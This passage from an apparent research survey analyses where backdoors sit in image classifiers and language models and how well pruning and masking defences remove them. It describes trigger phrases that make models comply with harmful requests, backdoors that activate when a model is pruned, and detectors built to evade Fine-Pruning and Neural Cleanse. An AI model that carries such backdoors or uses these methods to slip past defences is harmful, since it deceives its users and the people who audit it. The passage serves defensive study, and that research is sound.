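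The number of channels a detector needs depends on the trigger. One channel was enough for a patch, but a colour filter applied to the whole image was hard to recognise even with three. VGG-16 had an accuracy of 73.36% on ImageNet before the attack. The attacker could get an attack success rate of 92.36% with a clean accuracy of 63.01%, or a success rate of 17.97% with a clean accuracy of 70.21%.

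Fine-Pruning failed to remove the inserted detector from a VGG-16, even though this kind of backdoor is clearly separate from the rest of the network. The ASR was 97.75% before Fine-Pruning and 99.03% after it. In a VGG-16 backdoored with poisoned data, Fine-Pruning reduced the ASR from 100% to 0%. Clean accuracy fell by about 20 points in both networks. Fine-Pruning removes channels that are dormant on clean images, but the inserted channel may be active on them in the pruned layer, because the detector only has to be inactive at its final output.

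Neural Cleanse also failed to recover the trigger from the network with the inserted detector, although it found patches matching the trigger, with a size below 5, in the poisoned network. The patches it recovered from the network with the detector had a size above 40 and resembled a bird, the target class. They worked about as well on the network before the attack, so they did not depend on the backdoor. Qi and colleagues suggest that small changes to the image affect the large classifier much more than the narrow detector, so the search finds patches that act on the classifier.

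By contrast, STRIP, a defence that examines the network's behaviour on each input, worked slightly better on the inserted detector than on the poisoned network. It overlays other images on an input and checks whether the prediction stays the same, which usually happens when a trigger is present. At a 10% false-alarm rate, it caught 89.25% of triggered images for the inserted detector and 81.70% for the poisoned network. It was much less effective against more complex triggers.

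### Drawing the backdoor into replaceable layers

A defender who trains a network on suspect data can also influence where the backdoor forms. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Trap and Replace*, divide a classifier into a stem, which contains most of the layers, and a head, which turns the stem's output into a class. During training, they attach a third part that tries to reconstruct the original image from the stem's output. The training minimises

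$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda_1 \Big( \|\hat{x} - x\|_2 + \lambda_2\, \mathrm{TV}(\hat{x}) \Big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong classes, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstructed image, and TV (total variation) is large when neighbouring pixels differ a lot. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weight of each term.

A stem that replaced a stamped car's features with an aeroplane's would make the car impossible to reconstruct. The reconstruction task therefore trains the stem to preserve the image's content, so the head learns the link between the trigger and the target class. The defender then discards the head and trains a new one on a small set of clean images, without changing the stem.

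On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues used 2,500 clean images and tested ten attacks, each with 10% of the training data poisoned. The average ASR fell from 97.95% to 4.75%, and clean accuracy fell from 88.54% to 82.93%. The loss of accuracy has little to do with the backdoor, since the method lowered accuracy by a similar amount on unpoisoned data, from 89.81% to 83.87%. On German traffic signs, the average ASR fell from 97.94% to 1.41%, and clean accuracy fell by only about one point.

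The next table gives the ASR for four attacks on CIFAR-10 when one of the two steps is missing. The last two are clean-label attacks.

| Training and head | Faint pattern | Watermark | Ramp signal | Patch on distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reconstruction, new head | 99.99% | 51.87% | 26.96% | 45.81% |
| Reconstruction, original head | 99.96% | 99.81% | 97.24% | 92.46% |
| Reconstruction, new head | 0.72% | 12.01% | 0.01% | 5.37% |

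The network learns the backdoor with or without the reconstruction task, but the task changes which part of the network learns it. The effect depends on the task's weight, $\lambda_1$. For the faint pattern, the ASR with a new head was 99.99% when $\lambda_1$ was 0, 53.77% when it was 1, and 0.74% when it was 10, with the same data and classifier design each time.

Wang and colleagues could not confine the backdoor to an arbitrarily small part of the network. When the head was only the final layer, the attack success rate stayed above 96% for all four attacks they tried. Their standard head has three of the network's 14 layers. They call it lightweight, but it contains roughly 43% of the weights because the last layers are the widest in this design (a Wide-ResNet-16 of standard width). With five layers in the head, the defence still worked, but clean accuracy fell to between 73% and 78% because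 there were too few clean images to train so much of the network.

The defence leaves some information about the trigger in the stem. The stem has to pass on enough information to reconstruct stamped images, including the patch, and the original head could not respond to the trigger without it. The defender confines only the trigger's association with the target class to the head. The stem is therefore still necessary for the backdoor before the head is replaced, but it is not sufficient to make a newly trained head show the backdoor.

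An attack designed to place the backdoor in earlier layers did not overcome this defence. In one version, the ASR with a new head was 90.62% without the reconstruction task and 4.56% with it.

### Backdoors that appear after pruning

The attacks in *Silent Until Sparse* exploit 2:4 pruning, which keeps the two largest of every four adjacent weights and lets some graphics processors run networks faster. They divide an image classifier's weights into the half that pruning will keep and the half it will remove. The kept weights do the clean task and contain the backdoor, which the other weights suppress until the user prunes the network.

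Suppose a neuron that promotes the target class has the weights 0.8, −0.4, −0.4 and 1.2, and the trigger produces the input (1, 1, 1, 0). Before pruning, the neuron outputs 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. After 2:4 pruning, only 0.8 and 1.2 remain, and the same input gives 0.8. The negative weights must stay smaller in magnitude than the positive ones, or pruning would keep them.

The experiments cover ten networks and two versions of the attack. Before pruning, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 3.7% for one version and 4.1% for the other, with clean accuracies of 92.5% and 92.0%. After pruning, the average ASR was 99.9% for both, and clean accuracy rose by about one percentage point, so the suppressing weights seem to interfere slightly with the clean task.

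Some software rearranges the columns of weights before pruning to keep more of the large ones. This reduced an earlier attack's average ASR from 99.4% to 67.9%. *Silent Until Sparse* proves that the columns in the second version of its attack are already in the best arrangement, and that version's average ASR stayed at 99.9%.

Defences applied to the full network did not help. Neural Cleanse never flagged the target class. Another method removes channels with an unusually strong influence, but the attack success rate was still at least 96.9% after the user pruned the network. Fine-tuning the pruned network on clean images left the attack success rate at 99.7% or more.

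Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, applied the same principle to five language models with seven to nine billion weights. Pruning alone switches on the planted behaviour, with no trigger in the input, so the attack is not a backdoor in the strict sense. Depending on the behaviour planted, the pruned models complied with harmful requests up to 95.7% of the time, refused harmless ones up to 98.7% of the time, or inserted a chosen word into their answers up to 99.5% of the time.

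The unwanted behaviour is in the half of the weights that pruning is least likely to remove. A much smaller set masks it, using 5% of the weights for the first two behaviours and 1% for the third. In many cases, pruning removed more than 99% of this masking set. The attacker does not need to know which of three common pruning methods the user will choose, because the methods rank weights similarly. Since the masking set is small, moderate pruning can be enough to expose the behaviour, and Egashira and colleagues included tests that removed only 20% of the weights.

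These percentages are small, but 1% of seven billion weights is still 70 million. The figures also depend on the attackers' choices. They decided in advance to let half of the weights learn the behaviour, so the experiments do not show that the behaviour needs that many.

### What this means for ordinary poisoning

These experiments show that one cannot infer where a backdoor is in a network from how the network behaves. Before any defence, the poisoned VGG-16 and the one with the inserted detector performed similarly, with clean accuracies of 93.11% and 92.40% and ASRs of 100% and 97.75%. But Fine-Pruning removed only the poisoned network's backdoor. Its success on poisoned networks must therefore depend on how training on poisoned data arranges a backdoor, since a working backdoor can be arranged differently.

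The inserted detector also shows that a network as small as Chen and colleagues' winning Trojan ticket, which has 139 weights, can respond selectively to a trigger. The detector is a path of 135 convolutional weights in VGG-16 that can recognise a patch. The attacked networks keep a clean accuracy above 92% on CIFAR-10, so the detector cannot be sending most ordinary images to the target class. But Qi and colleagues trained their detector only for this task and joined its weights into an unbroken path. Training on poisoned data rewards correct outputs and does not directly favour anything so compact.

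The best evidence here about ordinary poisoning is a control in which Wang and colleagues trained without the reconstruction task and then replaced the head. For the faint pattern, the ASR was 99.99% even though the new head was trained without the trigger, so the first 11 layers must already have made triggered images look like the target class. This fits an analysis of the stem's output, where triggered cars fell among the aeroplanes. For the ramp signal, the ASR was only 26.96%, so much more of that backdoor depended on the original head. The place where a trigger becomes linked to the target class therefore varies between attacks on the same network design, even when no one chooses it.

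In pruning-activated attacks, the half of the weights that survives 2:4 pruning passes the test for sufficiency even though the full network barely responds to the trigger. This half has a high ASR without further training, and its high clean accuracy keeps the untriggered target rate low. A backdoor in a subnetwork is therefore not evidence of a working backdoor in the full network, whose ASR has to be measured as well. Chen and colleagues' full networks did have a working backdoor, but a ticket pruned from them could still respond to the trigger differently than the full network does.

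Researchers could also use networks with an inserted detector to test methods meant to locate backdoors, since they know which channels were inserted. They could run a mask search on such a network and count how many of the inserted channels it finds and how many other channels it removes.

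## Locating language-model backdoors when the trigger is known

Researchers who plant a backdoor in a language model know its trigger, so they can run the same prompt with and without the trigger and compare what happens inside the model. They can also measure how much the attack success rate (ASR) falls when they remove a component. A defender usually cannot do this, so the methods in this section are mainly useful for studying where backdoors sit.

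Most language models are transformers, which split a text into tokens and keep a long list of numbers for each token. This list, the residual stream, runs through all the layers, and each layer adds to it:

$$h_i = h_{i-1} + \sum_j a_{ij} + m_i.$$

Here $h_i$ is the list after layer $i$, $a_{ij}$ is the output of attention head $j$, and $m_i$ is the output of the layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron). The MLP is a block of neurons that, unlike an attention head, processes each token separately. Because the layer adds these outputs, an experimenter can ablate a head or an MLP by removing or replacing its term in the sum.

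### Two masks trained together

*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) treats the search as a training problem. The method leaves the weights of a backdoored model unchanged and trains a mask that switches units on and off. For backdoors, the units are mostly neurons, which the paper defines as every output of a weight matrix, in attention as well as in the MLPs. Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.4 million such neurons if all the matrices in its layers count.

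Each unit has an adjustable number $z$, which a sigmoid function turns into a value $m$ between 0 and 1. The mask entry $\hat m$ is 1 if $m$ is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Training normally works out how a small change in a number would affect the error, but a small change in $m$ almost never changes $\hat m$, so the answer would nearly always be zero. The straight-through estimator gets around this. It runs the model with $\hat m$ but calculates the adjustments as if the mask entry were $m$:

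$$m^{\text{ste}} = m + \text{sg}(\hat m - m),$$

where sg marks a term that the calculation treats as constant. For example, Yu and colleagues start each $z$ at 0.2, so $m$ is about 0.55 and the unit is fully on. If weakening the unit would reduce the error, training lowers $z$, and the unit switches off once $z$ falls below zero. Adversarial Neuron Pruning trains fractional entries and rounds them at the end, so the network it finally prunes differs from the one it trained.

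To locate a backdoor, Yu and colleagues train two masks at once. The mask $c$ should leave a "clean subgraph" that behaves normally even when the trigger is present, and the mask $b$ should leave a "backdoor circuit" that produces the attacker's output on its own. Both are subnetworks in the sense used so far. The loss is the sum of three terms, shown here with the weights for neurons:

$$\begin{aligned}
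L_{\text{clean}} &= \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(f_c(x), f(x)) + \ell(f_c(T(x)), f(x))\big],\\
L_{\text{backdoor}} &= \mathbb{E}_x\big[-\ell(f_b(x), f(x)) + \ell(f_b(T(x)), y_t)\big],\\
L_{\text{sparsity}} &= \sum_u \big[\,c_u b_u + 0.5\,(1-c_u) + 5\,b_u\,\big].
\end{aligned}$$

Here $f$ is the backdoored model, $f_c$ and $f_b$ are its masked versions, $T$ adds the trigger to a prompt, $y_t$ is the attacker's output, and $\ell$ is a penalty for the difference between two outputs. The clean term trains the clean subgraph to match the full model's answer to the trigger-free prompt, whether or not the subgraph's own input contains the trigger. The backdoor term trains the circuit to give the attacker's output when the trigger is present. The minus sign in this term also rewards the circuit for differing from the model's normal answers, so the objective itself causes the circuit's poor clean performance,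 as with invertible masks.

The sparsity term favours a large clean subgraph, a small circuit and little overlap between them. For a single unit, it comes to the following:

| The unit belongs to | Cost |
|---|---|
| The clean subgraph only | 0 |
| Neither | 0.5 |
| The backdoor circuit only | 5.5 |
| Both | 6 |

The loss is 0.5 lower when the clean subgraph leaves out a unit that the circuit needs. Yu and colleagues report that backdoor and utility components are "orthogonal", meaning that the two sets barely overlap. The search partly imposes any such separation, because it selects for masks with little overlap.

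### Removing neurons from the backdoored models

Yu and colleagues planted three backdoors in each of two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, by fine-tuning the models on 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. The refusal backdoor makes the model give a fixed refusal when the prompt starts with a nonsense phrase. The jailbreak backdoor makes it comply with harmful requests when the letters "cf" appear anywhere in the prompt. The mislabelling backdoor makes it misclassify news items that another language model has rewritten in a poetic style. Yu and colleagues then trained the masks on 100 examples, which took about half an hour.

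The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) before and after removing every neuron outside the clean subgraph, for prompts from the dataset used for poisoning and from a different one. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model and backdoor | Neurons removed | ASR, same dataset | ASR, other dataset | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, refusal | 0.42% | 100.0% → 0.0% | 100.0% → 0.4% | 68.8% → 67.2% |
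| Llama, jailbreak | 0.13% | 90.6% → 5.5% | 96.1% → 5.5% | 69.4% → 67.9% |
| Llama, mislabelling | 0.14% | 100.0% → 15.2% | 100.0% → 30.1% | 69.7% → 66.4% |
| Qwen, refusal | 0.18% | 98.8% → 1.2% | 99.6% → 5.5% | 75.5% → 75.7% |
| Qwen, jailbreak | 0.13% | 85.6% → 6.3% | 89.5% → 6.3% | 76.1% → 74.6% |
| Qwen, mislabelling | 0.08% | 100.0% → 10.9% | 100.0% → 6.6% | 77.2% → 76.3% |

The paper's headline result, in the first row, is that removing 0.42% of the units reduces the ASR from 100% to 0.4% and keeps over 99% of general utility, averaged over three tests. The model keeps 99.3% of its score on school mathematics problems and 97.7% on MMLU. Clean behaviour changes more on prompts like those used for fine-tuning, where the word overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers falls from 80.2% to 72.1%.

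The mislabelling backdoor in Llama was the hardest to remove. Its trigger is a style rather than a fixed string, so the model may detect it in more ways. Some of the remaining errors may also be ordinary mistakes, since poems are harder to classify than news reports.

### The circuit on its own

In the refusal case, the Llama backdoor circuit keeps 1.7% of the neurons and has an ASR of 100% with the trigger and about 0% without it, so it responds to the trigger rather than refusing everything. Chen and colleagues did not report this test for their tickets. Across all six combinations, the circuits keep between 1.2% and 8.9% of the neurons.

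Each circuit is enough to produce the backdoor behavior, but it may not behave as the full model does. For the jailbreak backdoor, the circuits have an attack success rate of 100%, compared with 90.6% and 85.6% for the full models. Training a mask on triggered examples can therefore strengthen a backdoor as well as isolate it.

The neurons that disable the backdoor when removed are also largely different from those that produce it alone. *SafeSeek* treats them as the same set, but in the Llama refusal case the removed set contains 0.42% of the neurons and the circuit 1.7%. The reported overlap between the circuit and the clean subgraph is 1.70% of all neurons. That is a small share of the model, which is why the paper calls the two orthogonal, but it is practically the whole circuit. If one picked 1.7% of the neurons at random, the expected overlap with a clean subgraph that keeps 99.58%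 of them would be

$$1.7\% \times 0.9958 \approx 1.69\%.$$

Allowing for rounding, at most about an eighth of the neurons removed from Llama can belong to the circuit, compared with up to about 60% for Qwen. So the Llama circuit produces the backdoor without most of the neurons that the full model needs for it, and nearly all of the circuit's neurons stay in the clean subgraph. This may be because other parts of the full model suppress the backdoor and the removed neurons help to counteract them. The figures do not support the claim that the circuit is separate from the clean task, even though the loss rewarded separation.

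The published controls vary the method's settings. Without the straight-through estimator, the search removed only 0.10% of the neurons, but the ASR and the score on mathematics problems both fell to zero, and MMLU fell to 25.9%, close to chance. Removing so few neurons can therefore ruin a model, which makes the share removed a poor measure of how much the model depends on them. In the main results, the utility scores rule out such a collapse. The controls do not include a comparison with random masks of the same size or a search for the same behaviour in a model without the backdoor.

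In another control, masking only attention heads removed 37 of Llama's 1,024 heads (3.61%) and left an ASR of 6.6% on the same dataset and 14.4% on the other, with almost no loss on the utility tests. The same backdoor can therefore be disabled by removing only heads or by removing neurons, and where the search finds it depends partly on which units it is allowed to remove.

Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned only the circuit's weights on clean data, leaving 98% of the Llama model's parameters unchanged. The ASR fell to zero, as it did with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. Fine-tuning an equal number of randomly chosen neurons would show whether the choice of neurons mattered.

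### Scoring attention heads one by one

An earlier method by the same lead author looks only at attention heads. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, first record each head's average output $\bar a_{ij}$ at the last token of triggered prompts. They then run a clean prompt $x$, replace the output of one head with this average, and measure how much more likely the attacker's output $y'$ becomes:

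$$P(y' \mid x,\; a_{ij} = \bar a_{ij})^{1/|y'|} - P(y' \mid x)^{1/|y'|}.$$

The exponent, where $|y'|$ is the number of tokens in $y'$, turns the probability of the whole output into an average per token. The head's score is the mean of this difference over many prompts. To check the scores, they remove the highest-scoring heads and test the model on triggered prompts.

They applied this to Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three backdoors: a sentence that changes a news label from "World" to "Sports", the phrase "Current year: 2024" that causes a fixed refusal, and the word "SUDO" that acts as a jailbreak. The table gives the ASR after removing different numbers of heads.

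| Model and backdoor | None removed | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, wrong label | 100.0% | 95.2% | 29.0% | 9.7% |
| Llama-2, refusal | 100.0% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama-2, jailbreak | 75.8% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5, wrong label | 91.9% | 85.5% | 59.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5, refusal | 100.0% | 87.5% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5, jailbreak | 78.9% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 54.3% |

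The claim in the paper's abstract that ablating about 3% of the heads (32 heads) reduces the ASR by over 90% is true for two of the six cases. In the Llama-2 refusal case, a single head raised the per-token probability of the refusal by about 20% on clean prompts, yet removing the four highest-scoring heads left the ASR at 100%. A head can therefore help activate the backdoor without being necessary for it, probably because other heads carry the same signal.

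The paper's backdoor vector is the sum of the average outputs of the 32 highest-scoring heads. Adding it to the residual stream at one layer raised the ASR on clean prompts from zero to between 27% and 100%, depending on the model and backdoor. Subtracting it on triggered prompts lowered the ASR to below 5% in four of the six cases. Vectors from 32 randomly chosen heads had little effect. The head ablations and *SafeSeek* both lack this kind of control. The results are for the best layer in each case, and the vector had almost no effect after layer 27.

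None of these experiments measured whether the models still worked. *Why Attack Success Rate Gives a False Picture of Backdoor Removal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats them for the refusal backdoor and has another language model judge the answers. With 32 heads removed from Llama-2, the ASR was 65% when only the exact refusal counted, similar to the original result. It was about 99% when every refusal counted, because the model often began with "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry". As more heads were removed from the Qwen model, it gave more good answers but also more wrong ones.

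Removing the heads also made both models refuse some ordinary requests without the trigger. This raised the untriggered target rate, if any refusal counts as the attacker's output. On Qwen, removing two heads was enough to harm responses to ordinary prompts, before the backdoor had weakened noticeably. By this test, the highest-scoring heads also affect clean behaviour.

The backdoor vector did better, but less well than expected from the ASR. Subtracting it from Llama-2 at layer 11, the best layer, restored good answers to 30% of triggered prompts, compared with 66% for prompts without a trigger. Layer 20 had looked best by ASR, but 69.5% of the answers there were a shortened version of the same refusal.

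*SafeSeek* probably does not have this problem. Removing the neurons raised the word overlap between the Llama model's answers to triggered prompts and the reference answers from 2.9% to 52.7%. The overlap was 50.1% before poisoning, so the model seems to be answering the questions again.

### Early MLPs and their low-rank replacements

In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) point to MLPs instead. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium (24 layers, 355 million weights) on book passages, 3% of which contained a three-word trigger followed by a toxic sentence. The ASR here is a classifier's average estimate of the probability that the model's text is toxic. It was 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without it, which makes this backdoor weak compared with those in the 8-billion-weight models.

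They ablated one attention module or MLP at a time by replacing its output with its average over prompts without the trigger. Ablating the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to between 0.13 and 0.19. Ablating the attention module in any one of layers 2 to 8 left it at 0.23 or higher, and ablating modules after layer 8 had little effect. Ablating either module in layer 1 made the text incoherent, so the low ASR there is uninformative.

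To test whether they had found the mechanism, Lamparth and Reuel replaced the MLPs with something much simpler. They collected a module's outputs, used principal component analysis to find the directions $a_1, \dots, a_r$ along which these outputs vary most, and put the following function in the module's place:

$$f_{\text{PCP}}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\,(a_i \cdot h)\,a_i.$$

Each term takes the component of the incoming residual stream $h$ along one direction, scales it by $\sigma_i$ and writes the result back in the same direction. With $r = 2$, the function depends on only two numbers computed from $h$, whereas an MLP in GPT-2 Medium has about 8.4 million weights. Lamparth and Reuel call this principal component projection (PCP) ablation.

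In three-layer toy models trained on lists of positive and negative words, replacing an MLP with a single direction was enough to reproduce the model's response to the trigger, a positive word after which negative words follow. The match is less surprising because an automatic search had chosen $\sigma_1$ to match the original responses, but this single factor had to fit five kinds of input at once. The response also depended on attention. In one toy model, ablating the attention module in the third layer lowered the response to the trigger from 0.35 to 0.08.

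In GPT-2 Medium, averaging out the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 together lowered the ASR from 0.29 to 0.12. Replacing these MLPs, using two directions for each, gave an ASR of 0.19, or 0.07 with other values of $\sigma$. The same replacements in a GPT-2 without a backdoor gave an ASR of 0.03, or 0.06 when Lamparth and Reuel also altered the model's representation of the trigger words. The two MLPs therefore contribute to the backdoor but are neither fully necessary nor sufficient for it.

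Another experiment makes the location less certain. Freezing one MLP during the poisoned fine-tuning lowered the ASR to between 0.12 and 0.14, whether that MLP was in layer 2, 13, 16 or 22. If the backdoor had to form in the early MLPs, freezing the one in layer 22 should have made little difference. Lamparth and Reuel suggest that freezing changes where the backdoor forms. They also caution that their results may not carry over to stronger attacks or larger models.

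### Whether the studies agree on a location

The studies identify different components, partly because they searched for different things. *Backdoor Attribution* scored only attention heads, so it could not have found an MLP. Lamparth and Reuel compared whole attention modules with whole MLPs, so they might have missed a few important heads if the module's average output was a good enough substitute. In SafeSeek, the same backdoor could be removed at either level. As in image classifiers, cutting the trigger's signal at any point on its path can disable the backdoor, so each study may have found whichever points it tested.

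The developers of the Gaperon models planted harmless triggers during pretraining. Three Latin-sounding words make these models continue an English text in French or German. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier analysis of the French trigger in the model with 8 billion weights. Early attention heads combine the trigger's tokens at its last position, the residual stream carries the signal through the middle layers, and the MLP in the final layer turns it into French words. This fits the finding that the backdoor vector works in early and middle layers but not near the end. It fits the results from GPT-2 Medium less well, since early MLPs mattered most there and late ones hardly at all.

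The attacks differ enough to explain some of this. Switching to French requires different processing from writing a toxic sentence or a fixed refusal. The models range from 355 million to 8 billion weights, and their backdoors come from full fine-tuning, LoRA or pretraining. An adapter attached only to attention matrices, for example, would confine all changes to attention, even if unrestricted training might have changed other parts of the model.

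The ablation method also matters. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), ablating a single head in certain critical layers lowered the ASR by 38% to 60%, much more than ablating single heads did in *Backdoor Attribution*. The experimenters made the head attend equally to all earlier tokens instead of setting its output to zero, which feeds an unusual mixture into later layers. They had also planted their own backdoors to merge with the unknown one, which may have concentrated them all in fewer heads.

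Comparing activations without ablating anything makes the backdoor look more spread out. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that many more pairs of heads attend to the prompt in almost the same way when the trigger is present. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) finds that trigger words draw attention away from other words, and that pruning the affected heads improves accuracy on triggered inputs. However, activation comparisons can pick out components that respond to the trigger without causing the attacker's output.

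Antoun and colleagues tested whether the features that detect a trigger also cause the backdoor's change of language. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activations down into a small number of active features, to look for features that are active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary ones. Many features in attention and MLP outputs detected the trigger reliably, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Features in the residual stream had more influence. For the French trigger, switching off a selected set in layer 15 lowered the rate of French continuations by up to 79 percentage points.

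The German trigger was as easy to detect as the French one but much harder to control. With autoencoders trained on the models' ordinary pretraining data, the best layer-15 feature for each language had a detection score of 0.946 out of 1. Switching off the selected features lowered the rate of French by 38 points and the rate of German by only 2. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the models' limited exposure to German may explain the difference.

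The Gaperon results contradict SafeSeek's conclusion that backdoors have components of their own, but not its overlap figures. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier et al., 2026) compared the heads that matter most for the trigger with those that normally determine the output language. The number of heads in both sets, divided by the number in either, was between 0.18 and 0.43. If the two sets are the same size, 31% to 60% of the trigger heads also help determine the output language in ordinary use. A backdoor that switches the output language may be especially likely to reuse existing components, because the model can already write French. A refusal backdoor in a chat model could do the same, since chat models have already learned to refuse.

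## Pruning language models when the trigger is unknown

SafeSeek and the removal method in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) both require the defender to know the trigger. A defender who doesn't know it can prune by a general rule and hope that this disables the backdoor before it damages the model's ordinary abilities. The defender can also search for text that has the same effect as the trigger, or monitor the model in use until someone enters the trigger.

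An early attempt to prune by a general rule failed. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) reports a test of Fine-Pruning on a backdoored language model. Removing a few dormant neurons lowered clean accuracy but left the trigger working, and removing more of them severely damaged both clean accuracy and the trigger's effect.

### Pruning half of a model

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested general pruning rules on a much larger scale with *ToxScreen*, a collection of about 800 backdoored models. They made these by fine-tuning six open models with 1 to 70 billion weights, usually poisoning 10% of the fine-tuning examples.

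One hypothesis is that backdoors are sparser than general abilities. Pretraining on varied data should spread a general ability over many components with redundant paths, whereas fine-tuning on a narrow set of poisoned examples should create a small, localised circuit. If so, pruning should disable the backdoor while preserving most of the model's general ability.

Hughes and colleagues compared five pruning methods. They removed whole attention heads, whole MLP layers, the smallest weights in the entire model, the smallest weights in each layer, or random weights. They applied each method to every backdoored model at sparsities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and compared the results with the unpruned models. The table gives their reported results for refusal suppression backdoors, which make a model comply with harmful requests, and sentiment steering backdoors, which make its answers strongly negative.

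| Backdoor | What they removed | ASR | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal suppression | Nothing | 21% | about 0.58 |
| Refusal suppression | 50% of attention heads | 10% | 0.43–0.45 |
| Refusal suppression | 50% of MLP layers | 7% | 0.43–0.45 |
| Refusal suppression | 50% of individual weights | 2% | 0.30 |
| Sentiment steering | Nothing | 46% | 0.58 |
| Sentiment steering | 50% of heads or MLP layers | 26% | 0.44 |
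| Sentiment steering | 90% | 61–81% | 0.24 |

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis holds for refusal suppression when they remove heads or MLP layers, because the ASR falls by half or more and the models keep about 75% of their MMLU score. But MMLU questions have four possible answers, so guessing alone gives a score of about 0.25. The share of the score above chance that remains is

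$$\frac{0.44 - 0.25}{0.58 - 0.25} \approx 58\%.$$

Removing half the heads leaves the models with about 58% of their measurable knowledge and 48% of their ASR, a small difference. Removing individual weights leaves about 15% of the knowledge and 10% of the ASR. Only removing MLP layers clearly favours the hypothesis, since it leaves a third of the ASR. For sentiment steering, the remaining shares of knowledge and ASR are practically equal at 50% sparsity, which agrees with Hughes and colleagues' conclusion that this backdoor is at least as distributed as general ability.

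The initial ASR of 21% for refusal suppression is also low, presumably because the average includes backdoors that barely took hold. The strongest backdoor in each of the six models had an ASR between 22% and 82%. The same backdoored models also complied with 0% to 45% of harmful requests that had no trigger, about 16% on average, so some of the 21% may be answers they would have given without a trigger.

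Hughes and colleagues do not report untriggered rates after pruning, so it is unclear how much of the fall to 10% or 7% comes from losing the backdoor. They also do not give separate results for different model sizes or for random pruning, which would show whether the choice of weights matters. They do not say how they chose the heads and MLP layers they removed.

### What the scores measure in a damaged model

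A pruned model may fail to comply with a harmful request because it can no longer write a useful answer. The classifier that scores refusal suppression checks whether the answer does what was requested, so incoherent text counts as a failed attack even if the trigger still suppresses refusal. MMLU is a poor check on this because its answers are single letters, and pruning could ruin the model's ability to write several coherent sentences of harmful instructions before it ruins its ability to choose the right letter.

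Counting refusals would distinguish the two explanations. A model that had lost its backdoor should again refuse harmful requests that contain the trigger, while one that pruning had only damaged should neither refuse nor give a usable answer. Hughes and colleagues check answers for standard refusal phrases, but they do not report how often these appear after pruning.

For sentiment steering, damage to the model could raise the score instead. Another language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, classifies each answer as strongly negative or not, and can output only yes or no. Its instructions contrast answers that are "over-the-top negative, doom-and-gloom, or dramatically pessimistic" with calm, neutral or professional ones. Garbled text fits neither description, but the judge may well output yes because the text is plainly not calm or professional.

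At 90% sparsity, the attack success rate (ASR) is higher than in the unpruned models, although the MMLU score has fallen to chance. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the backdoor persists and in some cases becomes stronger. But a model that answers multiple-choice questions no better than chance may not be able to write a coherent pessimistic answer at all. Chen and colleagues found a similar rise in ASR in image classifiers, and neither study reports how often the model produces the target output without the trigger.

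The strongest sentiment backdoors had untriggered rates of 1% to 3% before pruning, but these rates may have risen along with the ASR after pruning. Hughes and colleagues had also trained a matching model without poisoned examples for every configuration, so they could have pruned those models and given the models' answers to the same judge.

### Removing the heads that clean data needs least

*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) uses clean data to decide which attention heads to remove. Despite its title, the paper tests only BERT, a small language model from 2018, used here to classify film reviews as positive or negative. An unusual sentence structure triggers one backdoor, and a writing style such as that of the Bible or poetry triggers the other.

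Their first strategy scores each head by how strongly the error on clean data depends on its key weights, which help determine which words the head attends to:

$$I_h = \sum_{\text{batches}} \left\| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{h,\text{key}}} \right\|_2.$$

The method removes the lowest-scoring attention heads in steps until accuracy on held-out clean reviews falls below 85%, then restores the most important heads removed in the last step. The defender applies the resulting mask to the original model and fine-tunes the pruned model on clean reviews.

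The other five strategies change the score or the search. The first adds a penalty during training that pushes weights towards zero. The second removes heads with low variance, taking 20% in the early layers and up to 80% in the later ones. The third combines several models with randomly chosen heads removed. The fourth uses reinforcement learning to choose which heads to remove, and the fifth removes those whose output varies least when parts of the model are randomly switched off. The table compares the strategies with fine-tuning alone and with PURE, an earlier method that removes heads and then normalises attention. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of negative reviews containing the trigger that the model classifies as positive.

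| Defence | ASR, sentence structure | ASR, writing style |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 41.7% | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning only, higher learning rate | 33.4% | 28.2% |
| PURE | 34.5% | 29.5% |
| Gradient scores | 31.7% | 30.3% |
| Gradient scores with penalty | 33.6% | 31.6% |
| Variance, more removed in later layers | 37.4% | 33.0% |
| Random heads, several models | 37.5% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.5% | 28.1% |
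| Uncertainty | 37.4% | 29.5% |

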